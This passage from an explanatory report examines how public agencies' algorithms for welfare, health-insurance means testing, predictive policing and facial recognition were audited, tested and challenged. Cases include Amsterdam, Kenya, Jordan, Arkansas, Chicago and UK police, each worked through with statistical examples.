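Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose half the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women. A gap of 22 percent would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes equally. On these assumptions, the figures did show a gap, as the journalists said, but the city was right that it could not tell whether the model discriminated.

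The data have problems too. The city cooperated closely with the reporters, but privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so it ran their tests on its own computers. It could not reproduce its original split of the files into training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports found the differences too large to be rounding errors, though they did not change the overall picture.

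### Which check caught what?

| Check | When | What it caught | What the city did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of fairness methods | October 2020 | Corrections may not deliver | Relied on a correction in 2022 |
| Participation Council | Autumn 2021 to March 2022 | Discriminatory variables; doubts about proportionality and democratic control | Dropped variables and continued |
| Dry run | May 2022 | Bias against non-Dutch applicants and men | Reweighted the data |
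| Bias test on caseworkers | While developing the model | Bias against women and Dutch nationals | Promised a report, then postponed it |
| Internal and outside reviewers | Before the pilot | Nothing that stopped the project | Continued |
| Pilot | Spring and summer 2023 | Too many flags; signs of the opposite bias | Stopped |

The dry run was the most useful technical check because it revealed a large bias a year before the model affected any applicants. The pilot then revealed problems that the dry run had missed, but only by using the model on people who needed money. If half the flags were wrong, about 200 people went through an extra check unnecessarily, although for some of them it ended with the checklist.

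Of the bodies the city formally consulted, only the Participation Council advised it to stop before the pilot. The council objected that the possible gain did not justify the intrusion, and the pilot's results gave the city no good answer to that. The council did not predict that the model would flag too many people or become biased against women. The city treated the council's advice mainly as a list of variables to remove. This is a common risk in consultation, because developers can remove a variable much more easily than they can act on an objection to the whole project.

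The reviewers who approved Smart Check are harder to judge. The model they reviewed had passed its bias test, and the DPIA and FRAIA may have led to safeguards such as the checklist and the opt-out. The city carried out assessments before and during the pilot, but nobody seems to have asked how many applications would score above the threshold.

The public could learn from the register that the system existed, but the register is a poor guide to how the system performed. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, when it marked Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the current process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it can judge applications better than staff can. The pilot had put the claim about equal treatment in serious doubt almost two years earlier.

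### Three readings of the ending

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that the project was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024, unlike the other accounts.) The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

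On the most favourable reading, the safeguards worked. The city tested its model, found that it could not rule out discrimination, and stopped before using the system permanently. It also gave reporters the code and documents as soon as they asked. Rotterdam, by contrast, had left the bias test in its code unused. Amsterdam still saw a role for algorithms. On 10 October 2023, weeks before its decision to stop, the city government had told the local audit office that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

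De Zwart rejects this reading, arguing that the city used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". De Zwart questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do, and asks why the city doesn't build software to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. Bodaar, who had wanted a fairer check, now says the city won't use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

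The strongest argument against starting the project at all is that the city may not have needed a model. None of its tests compared the model with clearer rules or help filling in the form, and the three-year development made those alternatives harder to consider. The objection to judging people by past data is weaker, because Smart Check assessed whether an application was correct on the day someone submitted it, and caseworkers make the same kind of guess from experience.

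The third reading is that the city went back to a process it knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that stopping the model was also a decision to return to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why governments hold software to a higher standard than officials. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

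Çapkurt makes a related criticism of the alderman, who had stopped the project because bias could not be excluded with certainty. Çapkurt argues that it never can be, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but the argument is right. No caseworker could meet a standard of certainty either, so requiring it gives an advantage to whichever process has not been tested.

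The city would have needed to decide before the pilot how large a gap it would accept, and then collect enough cases to measure it. De Koning wanted about twelve more months of testing. On the assumptions above, the city would need around 800 wrong flags to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 22 percent gap between men and women. To get them, it would have to score about 6,200 applications, four times as many as in the pilot. Continuing the live trial would therefore have meant wrongly flagging some 600 more people to find out whether the model was unfair, so the alderman's refusal looks sound. A longer dry run could have produced the same evidence, though it would have taken up investigators' time.

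Amsterdam also has what it needs to repeat the bias test on its caseworkers, but the city has postponed its promised report on human bias several times. In 2024 an external committee was reading documents and interviewing staff to investigate an anonymous report about racism in the department that handles welfare, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council. The investigation may uncover misconduct, but it won't measure whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often than men.

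## How do wrongful refusals of benefits come to light?

Amsterdam could count its model's wrong flags because every flag led to a check and staff recorded the result. Agencies rarely keep such a record for wrongful refusals. When an agency turns away an eligible person, it usually stops collecting information about them and doesn't check later whether they qualified. These people aren't among the agency's flagged cases, so an auditor who tests those cases will miss them.

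The applicant may not recognise the error either. Michigan's claimants knew that they had not committed fraud, but an applicant who is told that others are poorer has no way to check. People who give up on the form aren't even counted as refusals. The evidence therefore has to come from other sources, such as a rebuilt model, interviews, home visits or a lawsuit.

### Why a predicted income misses some of the poorest

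Where most people have no payslips, many governments predict income from things an official can see or ask about, such as a household's roof, toilet or radio. Economists call this a proxy means test.

| | Households earning KSh12,000 a month | Households earning KSh28,000 a month | Average, which becomes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron roof | 30 | 20 | KSh18,400 |
| Tiled roof | 10 | 40 | KSh24,800 |

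If the government pays a benefit to every household with a predicted income below KSh20,000, it refuses the ten poor households with tiled roofs, a quarter of all poor households. It also pays 20 households that are better off.

If the government charges everyone 2.75 percent of predicted income instead of real income, a poor household that should pay KSh330 pays KSh506 or KSh682. The better-off households should pay KSh770 but pay one of the same two amounts. The total is KSh59,400 either way, so the government's accounts would show nothing wrong.

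More variables make the predictions better but still pull them towards the middle. Models of this kind usually predict the logarithm of consumption, which keeps a few very rich households from dominating. If *m* is the average logarithm and *y* is a household's true one, then the average prediction for households like it is roughly:

*m* + R² × (*y* − *m*)

R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. Suppose typical consumption in the countryside is KSh6,000 per person a month and R² is 0.46. For people who really live on KSh3,000, the model would predict an average of 6,000 × 0.5^0.46, or about KSh4,360. That is above Kenya's rural poverty line, which was KSh3,947 in 2021.

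### Kenya: rebuilding the model

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the national health insurer in October 2024. Salaried workers pay 2.75 percent of their wages. Other households answer dozens of questions about how they live, which a model uses to predict their income. They must pay the same rate on that predicted income, with a minimum of KSh300 a month. People who don't pay risk being turned away by hospitals or facing large bills, so overcharging a household can have the same effect as refusing it cover.

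Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises an investigation with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The authority ignored the reporters' request for the formula until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond, then disclosed the 43 variables and the type of formula, but not their weights. The reporters obtained the survey of about 17,000 households that the authority had used, estimated the weights from 80 percent of the households, and tested the result on the other 20 percent.

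The rebuilt model overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and underestimated that of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. It placed 39 percent of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group, and for the poorest quarter the figure was more than half.

The model was most likely to misclassify poor households with traits that usually go with a better income, such as having electricity, a head who had finished secondary school, or mostly female members. In Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife sometimes skipped meals, but they had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational school. The model would charge them more than two and a half times what they should pay.

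The reconstruction may differ from the real model if the authority adjusted its results afterwards. People may also answer an official form differently from a survey. But the errors are typical of the method. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency in which such models missed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households in four countries. The researcher Stephen Kidd found higher error rates in similar schemes, 82 percent in Indonesia and 90 percent in Rwanda, according to iAfrica. Part of that difference may come from the size of each scheme's target group, because errors rise as the group gets smaller.

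In The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design of the Kenyan system, says the government chose to classify rich households correctly, even though that meant overcharging more poor ones. The reasoning was that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

The argument works only if poor people can recognise the mistake, appeal quickly and get a proper answer. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, learned how much she had to contribute when she was at a hospital with a badly broken leg. She needed to pay KSh7,800, a year's contributions, before an operation. Her friends raised less than half of that, and the hospital sent her home for a week. Florence Atieno, who was pregnant, tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her without giving a reason.

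Shortly before launch, the consultancy IDinsight reported that the survey was out of date and contained few households from the poorest areas. It called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". IDinsight proposed changes that were supposed to improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent. When the reporters tested the changes, the share of low-income households placed in the correct payment band fell from 54 to 47 percent. IDinsight says improving the model's overall performance was outside its task. In November 2025 the authority told the reporters it was still using the original formula, so it is unclear whether the authority ever adopted the changes.

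The authority replied in May 2026 that its model favours low-income households. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that, by the authority's figures, 92 percent of informal-sector households are assessed at KSh850 a month or less, and 45 percent at KSh300 to KSh500. These figures don't refute the criticism, because they show what people are charged but not what they earn. A rural family of four living at the 2021 poverty line would owe about KSh434. If the authority charged that family KSh850, the family would pay almost twice what it should and still count towards the 92 percent.

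The authority's better argument is that the old insurer's flat KSh500 charge for informal workers took up to 5 percent of a poor household's income (Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*). That is a fair criticism of flat fees, but a household on KSh10,000 a month now pays 6.5 percent if it is charged KSh650, the amount a Nairobi health volunteer says most of the people she registers must pay. The authority also said it would simplify appeals, and that the government pays for households it identifies as destitute.

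Kenya still uses the means test. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) reports 30.13 million registered people at the end of March 2026, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Of the 16.81 million principal members, 4.2 million had formal jobs, where employers deduct contributions. If most of them were contributing, only a small fraction of the 12.6 million informal members were. Overcharging is one possible reason, though people also don't contribute when they feel healthy or distrust the scheme.

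Stakeholders interviewed for *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026) feared that the test would exclude poor people and that applicants could manipulate it. In July 2026 President William Ruto announced plans to abandon means-tested university funding. A senator then asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026), but the government has not done so.

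### Jordan: asking the people who were refused

Jordan's Unified Cash Transfer, formerly called Takaful, pays poor families at least 40 dinars a month. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or other support, and on 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of 57 indicators or their weights.

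The formula became public later. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, had the agency's cooperation and print the full model, which uses a survey from 2017 and 2018. The agency ranks each family by this figure:

higher of predicted and reported income ÷ household size

The limit is 119.2 dinars per person a month. Eleven further filters exclude some families automatically.

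Using the higher of a family's reported and predicted incomes makes it harder to cheat by reporting too little, but it also means that the family can't correct a prediction that is too high. Suppose a family of four has an income of 400 dinars, or 100 per person. If the model predicts 500, the agency uses 125 per person and refuses the family, even if the family proves its true income.

Reported income can be too high as well. Applicants told Human Rights Watch that the website rejected forms on which their expenses exceeded their income, and ten said they had reported higher income or lower expenses to get through. The agency replied that expenses may exceed income by about 20 percent, and that it had introduced the limit because many people declared high expenses and no income.

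Dividing income by household size did more obvious harm. The agency counts only Jordanian members, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass on their citizenship to their children. A woman whom the researchers call Fatima had four children with her Egyptian husband, who died in 2022. The family's income was 300 dinars, or 60 each for her and the children. The agency counted her as a household of one with 300 dinars, which put her far over the limit. It rejected her three times and gave no explanation when she appealed. An assessor could have found this fault by working through the calculation for one such family on paper.

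Other indicators can misrepresent poverty even when the records are accurate. High electricity use lowers a family's chances of receiving benefits, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. In the village of al-Burbaita, people needed cars to fetch water, and some registered them in a neighbour's name to avoid losing benefits. The agency answered that about a quarter of recipients own cars, and that the only assets that exclude a family by themselves are a car under five years old and a business with at least 3,000 dinars in capital.

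Janz and Nimeh found that only about 2.5 percent of the families who were eligible by ranking did not receive the money. This figure measures whether the agency followed its own formula, so Fatima would count as correctly refused. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) estimates that the country's cash transfers covered 62 percent of the poor in 2021. The International Labour Organization, which Human Rights Watch cites, put coverage at less than a third of the officially poor. Emergency payments during the pandemic may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

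Some refusals result from the limited budget. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect ranking would have left out many poor families. The World Bank, which finances the programme and helped design it, credits it with lowering poverty by 1.4 percentage points. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the programme with benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate that modest versions would cost less than 1 percent of national income in the first year. These benefits would remove the prediction errors, but they would cost more, and some of the money would go to families who need it less.

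The agency had already stopped using the ranking to set the size of payments after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary. In its 2025 *Request for Expressions of Interest*, Jordan's Ministry of Planning sought a consultant to test and introduce a "New Targeting Formula". That test should cover the old formula's errors and the families it counts as one person.

### Britain and Serbia: money that counts as income

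Human Rights Watch interviewed Universal Credit claimants for a 2020 report and found that the benefit's monthly calculation left some of them short of food or in debt because it ignored how often employers pay. The calculation deducts part of the wages a claimant receives in each monthly period. It is a fixed rule, separate from the fraud model for advances, whose fairness analysis the British department resisted publishing.

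In a simplified example, a mother earns £1,000 a month, and her benefit falls by 60 pence for every pound she earns above £300. She loses £420 of benefit a month, or £840 over two months. If her employer pays her early because payday falls on a weekend, both wages can count towards one monthly assessment period. She then loses £1,020 in that period and nothing in the next, which makes her £180 worse off although she earned the same. People paid every four weeks have two paydays in one period each year, and their benefit drops sharply in that month.

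The department defended monthly periods by saying they reflected how most people are paid. Four single mothers went to court, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the failure to adjust for shifting paydays was irrational. The government changed the rules that November for people with monthly wages. The wider problem remained because the court rejected a related claim in 2021 from a woman whose employer paid her every four weeks.

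In Serbia, the Social Card registry combines data from several state databases and alerts social workers when a claimant's records don't match. Amnesty International interviewed people who had lost social assistance. One mother lost hers after a charity gave her money for her daughter's funeral, which the system treated as income. The ministry said that social workers make the decisions and that the registry makes the distribution of benefits fairer.

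The number of recipients fell by tens of thousands after the registry began in 2022, but the drop alone doesn't show how many people were no longer eligible and how many were in this mother's position. Interviews can show how a wrongful refusal happened, but not how many there were. The Serbian organisation A 11 asked the Constitutional Court to review the law, and the registry stayed in use.

### Telangana: going back to the households

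The Indian state of Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to link records from different government databases. The records share no reliable identifying number, so the software matches them by name, address and other details. The state used the results to cancel the subsidised food cards of households that appeared to have a car, a business or a government job.

Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that a widow, Bismillah Bee, lost her family's food subsidy because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications. It didn't warn the households first, so many found out at the ration shop.

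An activist, S. Q. Masood, took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which in 2022 ordered officials to check the cancellations in the field. About 492,000 households applied for a review. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of these applications and found 15,471 households (7.5 percent) eligible.

If the same rate applied to all 1.86 million cancellations, the state would have wrongly removed about 140,000 households. The true number could be lower, because households with a good case were probably more likely to apply, or higher, because people who had moved, died or given up could not be counted. The state defended the software as a way to keep ineligible people off the rolls and refused to release its code.

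### Arkansas: errors that surfaced in court

In Arkansas, the people harmed kept their benefit but got too little of it. Nurses decided how many hours of home care disabled people received until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why.

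Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, heard similar complaints from many clients and sued. The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation revealed two errors by the software company. It had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The state, which had argued that the algorithm was more objective than nurses, had not found these mistakes itself.

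Programmers could have caught the coding errors before launch by running invented patients through both the written rules and the software. Clients could see only the number of hours they were allotted, so legal aid lawyers needed the power of a court to obtain the calculation. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule because officials had not properly informed the public before introducing it. This procedural ruling didn't settle how many hours a person with Dobbs's needs should receive. Arkansas replaced the algorithm in 2019.

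### South Africa: an appeal against the same data

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month. Applicants had to apply online, and the social security agency checked them every month against tax, unemployment insurance and bank records. If more than R624 reached someone's bank account in a month, the agency could refuse them, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative with no account. The agency approved roughly half of the applications.

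An applicant could appeal to a tribunal but could not submit new evidence. Suppose a woman's brother lends her R700 for medicine, and the agency treats the deposit as income and refuses her. The tribunal sees the same bank record, and she cannot show it that the money was a loan. A low success rate in such appeals would mean only that the tribunal had read the same data in the same way as the agency.

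The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the claimants' movement #PayTheGrants challenged these rules together. The claimants could describe refusals, and the researchers could show that far more people were poor enough to qualify than received the grant. The government argued that the grant was temporary, that the budget was limited, and that online applications were the only practical way to handle millions of people.

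In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government on the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence. It also ordered a plan to increase the grant, which had lost value through inflation. The government appealed, which suspends the order while the case is pending, so the ruling has not yet changed anything for the woman with the R700 loan.

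### What appeals and surveys could show an assessor

Agencies already hold some of the evidence that the reporters, lawyers and claimants had to collect. Jordan's National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and reported a 98 percent response rate, which measures how many people got an answer. An assessor would need to know what share of decisions the agency changed, why it changed each one, and whether particular groups, such as women with foreign husbands, appealed or succeeded more often.

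Appeals will still miss most wrongful refusals if few people make them. In a 2020 survey by the agency and UNICEF, 75 percent of applicants didn't know they had a right to complain about registration, and 67 percent had never heard of the helpline. The agency also had only 107 employees for the whole programme. If all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had 934 cases. A falling number of appeals could mean that the formula has improved or that people have given up.

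A better method is to check a random sample of refused applicants. Suppose an agency refuses 280,000 households, visits 500 of them at random and finds that 50 were eligible. It can estimate that about 10 percent of the refusals, or 28,000, were wrong, with a likely range of 7 to 13 percent. Jordan's fund surveyed 36,866 households in the field in 2025 (Zawya's *Jordan*), so 500 more visits would add little to its work. The visitors should collect facts about income and food without using the formula's own questions, or they will repeat its mistakes.

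National household surveys can help find errors before a system starts. The Kenyan authority had the same survey data that Lighthouse Reports later used, and could have counted how many poor households its formula would overcharge. An assessor should run that test on every version of the formula and publish the results by region, sex and household type. The data need to be recent and include enough very poor households. IDinsight's main objection in Kenya concerned these requirements. Later surveys could ask whether people had applied, what answer they got and whether they appealed. These surveys would also reach people who never finished the form, who don't appear in records of refusals or appeals.

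## What have audits and trials of police systems found?

Police cannot check most of their predictions as directly as a benefits agency can check whether it wrongly refused a family, by sending someone to look at the family's income. Nobody has a full list of the offences in a city or of the people who committed them, so developers train their software on arrests and crime reports, and auditors often have to judge the results by the same records. An arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed an offence, because prosecutors may drop the case or a court may acquit. Police forces keep many of the relevant records secret.

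### How extra patrols produce extra recorded crime

Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 1,000 drug offences a month. Drug deals rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the records contain only what officers on patrol find, about one offence per patrol. Officers used to patrol East more, so the records list 60 offences there and 40 in West. New software sends 80 of every 100 monthly patrols to the district with more recorded offences.

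| | Recorded in East | Recorded in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After 6 months | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| After 12 months | 1,020 | 280 | 78% |

After a year, East appears to have more than three and a half times as much crime as West, although the districts differ only in how many patrols they get. The software would pass a simple accuracy test, because 80 of every 100 new records come from the district it picked. If the software had divided patrols in proportion to the records, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40 indefinitely.

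Reports from victims weaken this feedback loop. If victims in each district also reported 100 offences a month, East would supply 180 of 300 new records, or 60 percent instead of 80. The loop should be weakest for crimes such as car theft, which owners usually report. An assessor can therefore first find out what share of the records came from officers' own activity, then compare the predictions with data that patrols affect much less, such as victim surveys or hospital records of injuries.

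### Chicago: a score for everyone arrested

From 2012, Chicago police used software to estimate who would shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviews the last two of six versions, which a university team built. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work.

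The software scored everyone arrested in the previous four years for any reason, including speeding, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. It could not score a gunshot victim who had never been arrested, because police gave identifying numbers only to people they had arrested. This was a serious gap because the programme was supposed to find likely victims as well as likely offenders.

Police used the scores to help choose whom to visit with offers of social services. District commanders could also consider them when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and officers wrote them into arrest reports. The scores counted arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person. Someone the police had visited could face harsher charges at their next arrest, so an arrest that led to no conviction could still do harm years later.

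The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so anyone first arrested in that time had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old one. Some users also misunderstood the scores. The police had identified about 16 percent of the scored people as gang members, but one district commander said 95 percent were members or associates. Police staff told the auditors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received them.

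According to Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and justice, the research organisation RAND found that the first version did not appear to have reduced gun violence. The police contested the finding and, when RAND published its results, announced that they were already using version 5. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions 2 to 5. A police force can avoid evaluation, even unintentionally, if it replaces its software faster than researchers can study it. Outsiders got the data behind the scores only after the Chicago Sun-Times fought a legal battle for it.

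The police ended the programme in November 2019, two months before the Inspector General's advisory came out. The auditors examined data quality, training and access, but did not test whether people with high scores were more often involved in shootings. They recommended that any successor treat arrests and convictions differently and that police evaluate it continuously.

### Los Angeles: points, patrols and parked cars

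The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers LASER, PredPol and ELUCD, a platform for surveying public opinion. LASER used a fixed rule to list "chronic offenders". From 2017, a person got five points for each violent-crime arrest in the past two years, five for each gun incident, five for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, and one for each "quality police contact". A gang member on parole with one violent arrest scored 15, the same as someone with three violent arrests who was neither in a gang nor on parole.

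Each police area listed its 12 highest scorers, regardless of how much violence it had. Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car, and commanders told some officers to seek the person out. These encounters could add points to the person's score, so the feedback loop could also affect individuals. Department staff told the auditors that only contacts connected with a gun counted, but no written guidance defined the term.

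The auditors found that police mostly did not follow the rule. In five of the eight areas they visited, staff chose people on colleagues' informal recommendations, and two areas didn't use points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Detailed points existed for only 255 people, and 44 percent of these had at most one arrest for violent crime. An assessor who read only the rule would have learned almost nothing about who was on the list, whereas reading Australia's debt formula was enough to find its fault.

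About 31 percent of the people on the active list were Black and 53 percent Latino, close to their shares of arrests for violent crime (34 and 49 percent). This comparison can show whether the selection made the disparity in arrests worse, but not whether the arrests themselves were biased. Bias in the arrests was the main complaint of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, which argued that the data came from racial profiling, according to Courthouse News.

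The direct effect on most listed people seems to have been small. Nearly half had at most one entry in the database after they were added to the list, and officers failed to find the person in about 70 percent of attempted parole or probation checks. The auditors linked one complaint and one use of force to the list. But they couldn't tell whether the programme had prompted the police activity in about half of all entries, so they may have missed some harm.

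PredPol used ten years of crime records, with no data about individuals, to predict where thieves would steal cars or break into them. It marked small boxes on a map for officers to visit during a 12-hour period. In earlier field trials in Los Angeles, crime was almost twice as likely in the boxes the software chose as in those chosen by police analysts. Patrols guided by the software cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction from patrols guided by analysts. A second study found no significant change in the proportion of minority residents among those arrested.

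An evaluation of LASER's pilot in one police area had reported a larger effect, a 19 percent fall in violent crime from 2011 to 2012, based on a comparison of that area's crime trend with those of 18 others. The PredPol trials are stronger evidence because they were randomised, although the researchers included founders of the company that sold PredPol. The second study compared the software with analysts who used the same department's records, so it suggests that the software was no more biased than they were, but doesn't show that either was unbiased.

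The Inspector General could not confirm the benefit. Patrol time in the boxes rose by 41 percent in 2018 and vehicle crime fell by 3 percent, but the department's two tracking systems gave different figures for how long officers had been there. For one area, one recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to the boxes, and 74 percent lasted less than a minute. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. Such short visits probably did residents little harm, but they also seem unlikely to have stopped many thefts.

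LASER's patrol zones had similar problems. Half of the hours recorded there came from unattended parked police cars. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and by 4 percent outside them, a difference too small to credit to the programme. The department suspended the list of offenders in August 2018, after a public meeting on the subject. It ended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020.

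### Face recognition: which errors at which threshold?

Testers can evaluate face recognition without relying on arrest records. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. Each search compares a picture, such as one from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and returns the photographs that score above a threshold.

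The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was a false match.

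| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

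At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. That ratio is unstable because the rate for white women is close to zero, but the gap of nearly ten percentage points is far too large to be chance. The false match rate for Asian people was 4 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test but also lost about 8 percent of the correct matches.

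A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the camera image, so who is harmed also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated the shares of false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the searches matched the make-up of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women, about 1 percent of those arrested, would be 9 percent of the false matches ranked first. White men, 69 percent of those arrested, would be 29 percent. The actual shares will differ because the test database was evenly balanced and the real one is not.

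The real false match rates are probably higher than those in the table at the same threshold, because the police database is about 100 times larger and contains many more lookalikes. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, so the software may find the right person less often in blurred security footage.

### How the police responded

UK police chiefs learned of the bias in the facial recognition technology in September 2024. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later they reversed the order, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

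The forces' complaint was serious, since some of the lost matches could have identified an offender. But if police photographs were as good as those in the test, a higher threshold would have lost only a few correct matches. A fall of three quarters therefore means that either most of the possible matches were false or police photographs are much worse than the test ones. Forces could have found out which by checking how many of the lost matches in a sample of earlier searches were the right person.

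The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would not say which threshold police now use. The official *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the police setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99 percent of searches. Based on the laboratory's figures, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The *Summary* describes these differences as bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

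The National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office draft findings in March 2024, and ministers knew in October, according to an answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of them only in late November 2025, a week before publication, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Officials had therefore held test results for 20 months that the regulator could have acted on. APCC (2025), speaking for the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed facial recognition without adequate safeguards.

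The Home Office bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. In the meantime, it relied on human checks, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must look at every possible match and find other evidence. The police inspectorate examined those checks and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. Some acted without enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

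The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can still be falsely matched. The inspection exposed weaknesses that the laboratory test could not have found, because the test did not include officers.

Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, has produced better figures. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests as a result. Fewer than one alert in 200 was wrong, compared with an estimated 68 flags in every 100 in Rotterdam. Ten errors are too few to tell whether errors fall more often on one group.

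The force used a threshold of 0.6 on a different company's software, whose scores are not comparable with Cognitec's. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory's 2023 study of that software found no significant difference between groups at 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, the study found a significant imbalance, with more false matches for Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A very small change in the threshold can therefore make the results unequal between groups, so an assessor should check it regularly.

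South Wales Police used live face recognition without first checking it for bias, one of the reasons it lost the Bridges case in 2020. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police later paused its own system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that every force should routinely test for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist.

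### Scores for suspects and prisoners

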